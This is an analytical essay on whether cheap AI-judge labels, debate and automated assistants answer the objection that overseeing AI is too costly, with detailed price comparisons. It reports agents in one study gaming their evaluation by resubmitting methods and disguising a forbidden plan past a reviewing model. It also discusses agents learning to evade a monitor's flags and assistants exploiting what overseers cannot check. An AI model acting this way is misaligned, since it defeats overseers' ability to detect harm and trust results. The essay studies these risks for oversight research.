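# Does cheap AI feedback answer the objection that overseeing AI costs too much?

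## What oversight costs and why the cost is an objection

Oversight of an AI system means assessing its outputs or actions, either to train the system or to decide whether to accept what it did. Each individual judgement, such as which of two answers is better or whether an action was safe, is called a label. Human raters used to supply almost all the labels for language models. Developers now also get them from judges, which are language models that do the rater's job for a small fraction of the price. An old objection to careful oversight is that it costs too much for developers to use. Cheap judges could answer this objection, but that depends on what labels do in training and why good ones are expensive.

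### How labels train a model

The best-known use of labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats InstructGPT's training recipe as canonical. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 before it released ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe in three steps.

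1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so one ranking of nine yields 36 labels. On these labels the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
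3. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher, with a penalty for straying far from the model of step 1. Nobody labels anything at this stage.

The reward model learns by predicting the raters' choices. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises the average of

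−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The quantity is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the rater actually made.

The reward model already saves money by reducing the amount of human feedback needed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote that having people reward a system directly is "prohibitively expensive" when it needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They asked contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a reward model on the answers. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough. RLHF has therefore always used a few human labels to guide a great deal of machine behaviour, and those labels are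 inconsistent. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data about 70% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, except that an AI judge replaces the human rater. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate answers. The researchers take the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescale them to sum to one. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, especially a small one, they run every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. They then use the resulting label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, to train a reward model, just as they would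 use a human's choice.

Lee and colleagues also tried a shorter method, direct-RLAIF, which drops the reward model and has the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This avoids a known weakness of reward models, which learn from the early model's answers and score its later ones less accurately. It also means that the judge rates every answer the model gives in training, which would be too expensive with human raters. People still write the judge's instructions and, in this study, they also compared the finished models.

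### More elaborate oversight

Comparing two short answers is about the simplest form of oversight. Researchers have designed more demanding procedures for questions that a rater cannot settle by reading the answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human or model judge, who picks the winner. In the paper's example, one system proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of weighing every consideration about both places. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question.

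In theory, debate can require little of the judge's attention. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure human oversight by the number of bits the judge must inspect. In their main construction, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge makes no mistake about the disputed step. It also counts bits rather than time, and an expert may need an afternoon to check a single step in a real dispute.

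AI-assisted critique keeps the human reviewer and adds a model that points out faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. To test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that were not there. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote fuller reviews than reviewers working alone, and they invented fewer problems than the model did by itself. The model's help improves the review, but a person still has to read the code.

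### The cost objection

The objection that oversight costs too much is at least as old as the term "scalable oversight", the usual name for methods meant to keep oversight accurate and affordable as AI systems grow more capable and numerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined the problem as one where a designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way to evaluate it, but doing so often is too expensive. The system may then behave harmfully because it extrapolates badly from a few samples.

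Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans offices. The true measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer uses quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt can do well by sweeping the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested using the slow measure rarely and combining it with frequent use of an imperfect substitute. RLHF has that structure, and so does any scheme in which people check a sample of a judge's labels.

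According to the cost objection, good oversight takes a lot of skilled human time per decision, and AI systems make very many decisions. A developer who pays for good oversight of all of them spends more, or releases later, than one who does not, and so falls behind. Developers will therefore not use oversight good enough to be safe, even if somebody has invented it.

The claim about time is easy to support when the work is hard. Contractors in the video-clip experiments of Christiano and colleagues answered in three to five seconds. The code reviewers whom McAleese and colleagues hired had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around fifty minutes per example, at least six hundred times as long. The two tasks differ, since writing a review takes more work than picking a clip, but difficult work needs that kind of review. A developer who wanted one judgement on each of 33,000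 prompts, the number in InstructGPT's ranking data, would need 46 hours of labour at five seconds each. At fifty minutes each, the same job would take 27,500 hours, or nearly fourteen people working full time for a year.

Long hours do not guarantee a good label either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, a model that does programming tasks by itself. The participants felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault.

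Agents have raised the number of decisions to oversee well beyond what a chatbot's raters faced. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for situations where agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, a load that compounds with each added agent. This overload shows up in people as approval fatigue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes in users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention to what they approve. Both papers draw on earlier research here and do not measure how common the problem is.

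*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Part of the cost of oversight may therefore be shorter runs, as developers limit the number of decisions to what people can check. Another result in the paper suggests that the amount of human review a system needs is hard to predict. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

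The claim about competition has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have mostly stated it as a requirement for their own methods. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask that training an aligned agent have no drawback in cost or performance, so that nobody has a reason to build an unaligned one. Irving and colleagues likewise want safe approaches to be competitive with unsafe ones. The history of RLHF is partly evidence against the claim. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, and Lambert writes that the companies that embraced RLHF early ended up ahead of those that doubted it. Labels that improve a product earn back what they cost, so the objection is stronger against oversight that improves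 only safety, such as a search for a hidden flaw that no customer would notice.

Law could also weaken the objection, since a cost that every developer must bear puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and deal with anomalies. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once the volume of material stays above reviewers' capacity. Under a legal duty of this kind, reviewers might sign off without spending the fifty minutes.

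### What nobody could assess, and what nobody can afford to

Discussion of scalable oversight has moved away from cost since 2016. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans, which makes the problem sound like a limit on human understanding. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris accepts that such a limit exists but thinks it is the less central case. More often, he argues, people could work out whether an action was good if they investigated it long enough, but the AI takes too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each.

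Suppose a project has B hours of human time for oversight and N actions to assess, an average of B/N hours per action. An action that takes c hours to assess properly is within budget if c is at most B/N. If c exceeds B, the project could not assess the action even by using all its hours, and Shlegeris notes that it then no longer matters whether one says "too expensive" or "impossible". If c is between B/N and B, people could assess the action but will not. For example, with 10,000 hours and a million actions, the average is 36 seconds per action, so a code change that needs a fifty-minute review falls well within this range.

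The comments under his post discuss that case. An AI agent fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits the change, and a reviewer has to rate it and decide whether it does harm, for instance by adding a security hole. The reviewer needs to know only how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be.

Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. He thinks it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if a project spent its whole budget on checking that action, but very plausible that it would go undetected on the ordinary budget per action. McAleese and colleagues, however, wrote in 2024 that models would soon produce work that even seasoned experts could not reliably assess. If Shlegeris is right, a large fall in the price of a label could let projects afford to catch many more dangerous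 actions, whereas if McAleese and colleagues are right, it would buy more labels of a kind that nobody knows how to get right.

The budget for overseeing each action can change. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each label, in which case it may be best to train them with far fewer labels, each much more expensive than today's. A developer would then care less about the price of a routine comparison and more about the quality of a long investigation.

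He also separates two ways in which oversight of a fixed quality can fall short. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't buy enough labels, and latency is too high when the labels come too late. Agents may then have to wait while a reviewer decides whether an action is safe, or training may suffer because the feedback lags behind the model. Amodei and colleagues noted both problems in 2016, when they wrote that a learning system might take too many exploratory actions for people to check, or take them too fast. More money improves throughput more easily than latency. A developer who hires ten times as many reviewers gets ten times as many reviews, but each still takes fifty minutes. A judge that answers in seconds would help with both throughput and latency.

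AI feedback would answer the cost objection only if it gave the information that the slower review would have given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. Whether this substitution works depends on how closely the model's probability tracks the human's and how its bias affects the model being trained.

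Experiments by Carro and colleagues give a reason not to assume that a model can replace a human judge. In their study, 507 people and several language models weaker than the debaters judged debates on scientific and technological topics. Debate raised the people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be chance (p = 0.068). The models still scored well above the people, although the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start from a mistaken belief. A procedure that helps a human judge may therefore not help a model, or may make its judgments worse.

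The question about cheap AI feedback therefore has two parts. The first is whether overseeing a decision costs less once the total includes the work people must do before they can rely on the AI judge. The second is whether the cheaper feedback is still oversight, meaning that it shows whether the answer was good or the action safe.

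## The case that cheap judges remove the objection

The argument that cheap judges answer the cost objection rests on four premises:

1. A judge's label costs far less than a person's.
2. Training on judges' labels works about as well as training on human labels.
3. Judging of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, while human labour does not.
4. Developers can spend what they save on more careful oversight, such as debates or repeated judgements.

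If all four are true, a developer can oversee its systems carefully for about what it used to pay for routine human labels, and a competitor gains little by skipping oversight.

The price gap is the easiest part of the case to support. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a human preference label at $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10, against less than $0.01 for a judge's label. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a judge's, using list prices that excluded costs such as annotator training. By either estimate, the judge is at least ten times cheaper. Experiments are needed to show that its labels also work.

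### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels on harm. They replaced those labels with roughly ten principles written in ordinary language, which they called a constitution.

Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers took a model that human feedback had already made helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its reply in light of a principle and rewrite it. They repeated this several times with randomly drawn principles, and trained a model to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, this new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a judge chose the one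 that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a single reward model on the judge's choices about harm and human labels on helpfulness, then used it for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. But the crowdworkers who supplied those older labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while those who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Some of the new assistant's advantage may therefore come from a better specification of what people wanted rather than from the AI judge.

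AI feedback also makes it easier to change what a model is trained to do, a saving that the price per label leaves out. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and a developer that changes its mind about how evasive a model should be has to collect new ones. With a constitution, the developer can rewrite a sentence and run the AI judge again. Bai and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for developing the method.

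Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the better reply, using 438 comparisons that the researchers had written themselves. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, provided they reasoned in writing before answering. Performance rose with size, and the researchers expected larger models to close the gap.

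They hoped that the method would let people concentrate on a small amount of high-quality supervision, and did not present it as a way to do without people. This is an early version of the idea that savings on routine labels can pay for careful ones. They wrote that a model supervising very capable systems has to become more capable along with them and stay aligned with what people want. They also warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

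### Human and AI labels on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on equal terms, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a conversation, and answering harmlessly. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, and the model they trained was the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For each task they trained one version on the judge's labels and another on existing human labels, then compared both with a baseline trained only to imitate example answers.

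Human evaluators then ranked the models' answers from best to worst, without ties. There were about 2,000 ranking exercises, each done by three people. The two trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline (averaging 164 and 161 characters, against 132), and people tend to prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the results for answers of equal length. The table gives the share of cases in which evaluators preferred the first model to the second, with the length-adjusted estimate in brackets.

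| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| RLAIF with a same-size judge against baseline | 68% (59%) | not tested |
| Direct scoring against baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |

On both tasks, the difference between human and AI labels was too small to distinguish from chance. Adjusting for length removed about half of the improvement in summaries for both kinds of label.

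On the harmless dialogue task, evaluators who rated each answer separately found 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. This was the only one of the three tasks on which the AI judge's labels clearly beat the human ones. However, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a finding that basic RLAIF increased harmlessness but sometimes made answers less correct, which led researchers to combine human and AI feedback.

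Two further experiments matter for the most capable models, since their developers have no stronger model to use as a judge. In one, Lee and colleagues replaced the large judge with a model the same size as the one being trained. This small judge agreed with human raters on 62.7% of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the large one, yet evaluators still preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time. In the other, they used the judge's scores directly as the reward, without a reward model. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from, so the model improved using its own assessments.

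A judge's labels can evidently be a good deal worse than human ones and still be useful for training. The reward models trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less well than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries), but the final models did equally well. Label quality still made some difference. When Lee and colleagues changed the judge's instructions so that its agreement with human raters rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, evaluators preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time, though that experiment compared only two models.

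These results all concern short texts that an evaluator can assess by reading. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, but neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement on it after adjusting for length. They still regard labels from trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment. Their results support the claim that AI labels train models as well as labels from ordinary raters do, and those were the cheapest human labels.

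### Where the improvement comes from

A model can improve after AI feedback without the feedback being the reason. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that developers often trained open models first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step might have helped only because it gave access to a better model.

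Sharma and colleagues trained several families of open models on the same set of user prompts. For RLAIF, they used 10% of the prompts for imitation and the other 90% for preference labels. GPT-4 or Claude then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Preference labels from a stronger model raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for most of the open models. But training the models to imitate answers written by GPT-4, without any preference labels, worked as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing.

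Their explanation is that preference labels can only rank the answers a model has produced. They illustrate this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions. A strong teacher's choices cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student's around the 40th. Training the student to prefer the better of two of its own actions improves it, but it rarely samples excellent ones, so it does better by copying the teacher.

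Sharma and colleagues also question whether getting preference labels from a model costs less than having it write answers. RLHF uses comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. But an AI judge has to process the prompt and both answers to produce a label, which may take more computation than writing an answer.

If imitating a stronger model works as well, a developer with access to one can train even more cheaply than the price of AI labels suggests. But somebody must already have made the stronger model safe, and the developer of the most capable model has nothing better to imitate. Lee and colleagues' experiments with a judge no stronger than the trained model are therefore more relevant to the cost objection. Their summarisation result has a similar weakness, though, because the baseline had learned to imitate human-written reference summaries,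 and evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those 79% of the time. The helpful-dialogue result, where one model was both judge and starting point, is harder to explain by a weak baseline.

The critique also has limits. The same model supplied the training preferences and scored the results, no people rated the answers, and there was no comparison with human labels. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback as developers were then using it. They consider AI feedback promising when the answers are varied enough and the labels are good enough.

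Later work has looked for ways to train a model with supervision no stronger than the model itself. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that preference training can succeed even when the preferred answer is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers and can become better than either. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model only criticises the stronger model's answers, without needing to know the right one. The stronger model makes better-informed predictions when it can see the criticism, and training then teaches it to make the same predictions without the criticism.

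*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a condition for a model to improve from a judge's preferences, whether the judge is stronger or not. Let G(π) be the average true quality of the answers of a model π. Now take two answers to each prompt, keep the one the judge prefers, and call the average quality of the answers kept G(best of 2). The condition is that

G(best of 2) − G(π) > 0

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and a judge chooses between two independent answers to each question. Both answers are correct a quarter of the time, and exactly one is correct half the time. If the judge picks the correct answer from those mixed pairs with probability p, the kept answer is correct with probability 1/4 + p/2. Setting p to 0.78, the large judge's agreement rate on summaries in Lee and colleagues' study, raises accuracy from 50% to 64%. The small judge's rate of 0.627 raises it to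 about 56%. A judge that guesses produces no gain, and one that systematically prefers wrong answers makes the model worse.

This helps explain how mediocre judges can train good models, since they only need to be right more often than wrong about the answers the model currently gives. *Rubric Curriculum RL* proves that a positive difference also leads to improvement under an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but does not claim to guarantee this in practice. The answers change during training, and a judge that was right about the early ones may be wrong about later ones. A judge's mistakes also tend to be consistent. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased and AI labels as the opposite, so errors in AI labels can affect the trained model systematically.

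Evidence from company practice is mixed. Lambert writes that models have largely replaced people in writing example answers, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. If AI labels were a complete substitute, those laboratories would probably have little reason to value human data, which costs more.

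### What the savings could buy

Lambert also reasons that human labour costs roughly the same from year to year, while the price of a given level of model performance declines. The two estimates quoted earlier, $0.06 per AI label in 2023 and less than $0.01 in 2026, are consistent with this, although they concern different tasks and models. His example of a judge is GPT-4o, released in 2024. A developer who always uses the newest judge, or lets it reason at length before each label, will not get the full reduction in cost.

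The savings could pay for methods such as debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue for three rounds before a judge decides. Each debate takes seven calls, six to the debaters and one to the judge. A cautious developer might run each debate five times and take the majority verdict, for a total of 35 calls. If a call costs between $0.01 and $0.06, the total is between $0.35 and $2.10, about the same as one human label for a simple comparison and far less than an expert's fifty-minute code review.

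More elaborate versions cost more. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports three-round debates in which the judge considers the arguments in both orders, which adds an eighth call. In some experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, each debater wrote sixteen versions of every argument and used the best. That raises the count to at least 97 calls per debate, or 485 for five debates. Those 485 calls would cost $4.85 to $29.10, not including any calls to choose among the versions.

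Length has an even larger effect, because every call has to process the material again. If the material is Q tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and each argument is L tokens, a three-round debate requires reading 7Q + 18L tokens. With a 500-token question and 200-token arguments, five debates require reading 35,500 tokens, or about a thousand per call. If the material is instead a 50,000-token record of an agent's work, the total is almost 1.8 million tokens, fifty times as many. If the price rises in proportion, the five debates cost between roughly $17 and $105. A person would also need hours to read such a record, so the AI judge may still be cheaper, but the comparison with a one-dollar label no longer applies.

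At these prices, developers could buy 35 calls for the cost of one human label, but whether 35 calls give a better answer than one has to be tested separately.

### The argument from volume

Another argument for cheap judges does not require them to be as good as people. When agents take millions of actions, people cannot review most of them at any realistic price, so the alternative to a judge's review is usually no review.

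In the project with a million agent actions, reviewers have 10,000 hours, enough to examine 12,000 actions at fifty minutes each. If they choose at random, they will see about 1.2% of the harmful ones. If a judge first assesses every action and flags 1% of them, including half of the harmful ones, the reviewers have time to examine all 10,000 flagged actions. Even though the judge misses half of the harmful actions, the reviewers see about forty times as many as they would by choosing at random. At $0.01 to $0.06 per action, the judge costs between $10,000 and $60,000.

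The example assumes that harmful actions look much the same to the judge whether or not anyone is trying to hide them. An agent that had learned what the judge misses could keep its harmful actions out of the flagged 1%, and the judge would then add little to oversight.

The argument from volume also assumes a fixed number of actions, but developers choose that number. They can limit how long agents run or what agents may do. In the example, the judge lowers the share of harmful actions that escape review from 98.8% to 50%. If the developer lets agents take twice as many actions because the judge's price is low, about as many harmful ones escape as before. The argument is therefore strongest where agents would take the actions anyway.

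### Oversight assistants

So far the judge has done the rater's job more cheaply. A more ambitious proposal is to use models for the work people must do before they can judge. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described the aim as having machines do all the cognitive labour of evaluation, so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. He based this on the principle that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. For example, finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, a programmer can check the claim quickly.

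Leike imagined using this in layers. People would train an assistant on tasks they can assess unaided, use its help to assess harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat. He also identified the main difficulty, which is knowing when to trust an assistant whose work people can no longer assess directly. An assistant might recognise that its overseers couldn't assess a task and exploit that.

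Some researchers have extended this into an argument that developers can understand their models better by using more computing power. Many oversight tasks involve a long search and then a short check. To find out whether a chatbot ever gives dangerous advice, a developer can train a second model to search for prompts that produce such advice, and reward it whenever a judge confirms a find. To learn what a part of a neural network responds to, a developer can have a model write a description, use the description to predict when that part will be active, and compare the prediction with recorded activity. Neither procedure needs a person for each attempt, so a developer can do more of it by buying more computing time. The model doing the oversight does not have to be better than people at everything, since it can practise a single task on the huge quantities of data that AI systems produce.

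This would weaken the cost objection more than cheap labels do, because it would replace skilled investigation, not just routine comparisons. But the quick check covers only what the search finds. A confirmed example of dangerous advice proves that the chatbot can give it, while a search that finds nothing may mean only that the assistant searched badly. If a judge does the checking, the assistant may also learn to produce findings that convince the judge but would not convince a person. Comparing predictions with recorded activity is safer in this respect, because the record does not depend on a judge's opinion.

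### Automated alignment researchers

Leike hoped that AI systems would eventually do alignment research, because he thought it was easier to evaluate than to produce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, devised training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared their results. For all ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

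The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each person was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, although the $960 excludes the cost of the processors used for training.

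Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result partly reflects luck because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the low price made so many attempts possible, and a developer who can afford 150 attempts may not mind that most of them fail.

In a smaller experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, in about 60 hours. With the best set, of about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% in an automated behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

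The agents' work also needed oversight, and they produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by running them again. A fifty-minute review of each, at $150 an hour, would have cost about $200,000. Chen and colleagues instead had models check the code before each run and search the records for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in some it had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. None of the 39 was a method the study reports as best. The count includes only the cheating that the monitoring model noticed, and Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

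People still chose the ten failures, and the study relied on extensively validated benchmarks. The agents could work cheaply because they could use those benchmarks to check their progress after every attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, where no such measure of progress exists. They also note that some failures have no benchmark because the failures are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

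## How human and AI labels have been priced

In published comparisons, a human label costs from about ten to several hundred times as much as an AI label. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, such as how many people rated each item and how many times the AI judge ran. The size of the gap matters for the cost objection because a tenfold saving pays for a much smaller amount of careful oversight than a five-hundredfold one.

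### Rebuilding the sums

The claim that models label more cheaply than people is older than RLAIF. Wang and colleagues made it for GPT-3 in 2021. Lee and colleagues cite that work and give a full calculation of their own for choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. For the human price they used Google Cloud's annotation service, which then charged $90 to $129 per thousand units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and the two summaries averaged 304 words together, so one label costs

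304 ÷ 50 × $0.11 ≈ $0.67

For the judge they used the 2023 price of GPT-4, which was $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. The judge reads 830 tokens and writes a 61-token explanation. It does this twice, because the researchers reverse the order of the summaries:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 ≈ $0.057

The human label therefore costs about twelve times as much as the AI label. A developer who accepted the bias from answer order could run each pair once and halve the cost of the judge. The 304 words of instructions, roughly 400 tokens, make up about half of what the judge reads and a good part of the cost, whereas a person would read them once and remember them. The price is also for a different model from the one used in the training experiments, where the labels came from PaLM 2 Large.

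Lee and colleagues say they left out the cost of training annotators, the difference in price between experts and crowdworkers, and the cost of setting up the judge. Annotator training and expert pay would raise the price of human labels, while setup would raise the price of the judge's labels, so the full ratio could be higher or lower than twelve.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company Tencent, arrived at a much larger ratio in *HRLAIF*, using ChatGPT as the judge. They collected nine answers to each prompt, which make 36 pairs, and ChatGPT's judgments cost an average of ¥0.32 per prompt. They put human labels at ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators labelling each pair, and about ¥150 per prompt in total. On that total, human labels cost about 470 times as much as ChatGPT's.

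The ¥150 total doesn't match the price of ¥6.3 per pair. At that price, 36 pairs would cost ¥226.8, which would make the ratio about 710, and ¥150 would pay for only about 24 pairs. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The human price also covers three annotators per pair. With one annotator at ¥2.1, the 36 pairs would cost ¥75.6 and the ratio would fall to about 240. People could probably do the job for even less by ranking all nine answers at once, as InstructGPT's contractors sometimes did.

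Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives order-of-magnitude prices without showing a calculation. Its 2026 figures are $1 or more for human data and less than $0.01 for AI feedback, which makes human data at least a hundred times as expensive. Its upper figure for human data is more than $10 per prompt, but a prompt can come with one pair of answers or with dozens, so this may not be the price of a single label.

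### Labels, datasets and results

The ratio can change a great deal within one study, depending on what the researchers divide the cost by. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and AI labels for training small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or $0.083 per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. By this measure a human label cost 77 times as much as an AI one. (Hakimi and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues, which put ChatGPT's labels at about a thirtieth of the crowdworkers' price.)

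Hakimi and colleagues describe the AI labels as costing roughly one-tenth as much as the human ones. They are comparing the total cost of two training sets, $316 for 3,800 human-labelled comments and $28 for 24,774 AI-labelled comments. For the same number of labels, human labelling costs 77 times as much as AI labelling. The ratio drops to eleven if the developer buys 6.5 times as many AI labels as human ones.

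Paying for extra AI labels improved one classifier but made another worse. Hakimi and colleagues scored classifiers by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives hostile and other comments equal weight. ModernGBERT scored 0.726 with the human labels ($316), 0.760 with the same number of AI labels ($4.10), and 0.771 with the larger AI set, which cost more than the small one. With the same three sets, german-bert scored 0.740, 0.736 and 0.718.

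The price of $0.083 is also too high for a single human label. Of the crowdworkers' 5,000 comments, the 3,800 used for training received one label each, while the 1,200 used for testing received between three and six each. Dividing $416 equally among all the comments therefore counts part of the cost of labeling the test set as a cost of labeling the training set.

The study's pay figures give a better estimate of the price per label. In the main phase, six people worked three hours each and together produced 6,650 labels, taking about ten seconds per label. Including the recruitment platform's fee, this phase cost about $288, or $0.043 per label. At that rate, the training labels cost about $165 and the test labels about $251. A human label then costs 40 times as much as an AI label, and the whole human training set costs six times as much as the AI one.

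In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) studied what a fixed budget could buy. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to be helpful or to summarise, using either existing human preference data or synthetic examples. For each synthetic example, one model wrote a conversation with two possible answers, and a second model, Qwen-3-32B, judged which was better. Each synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation.

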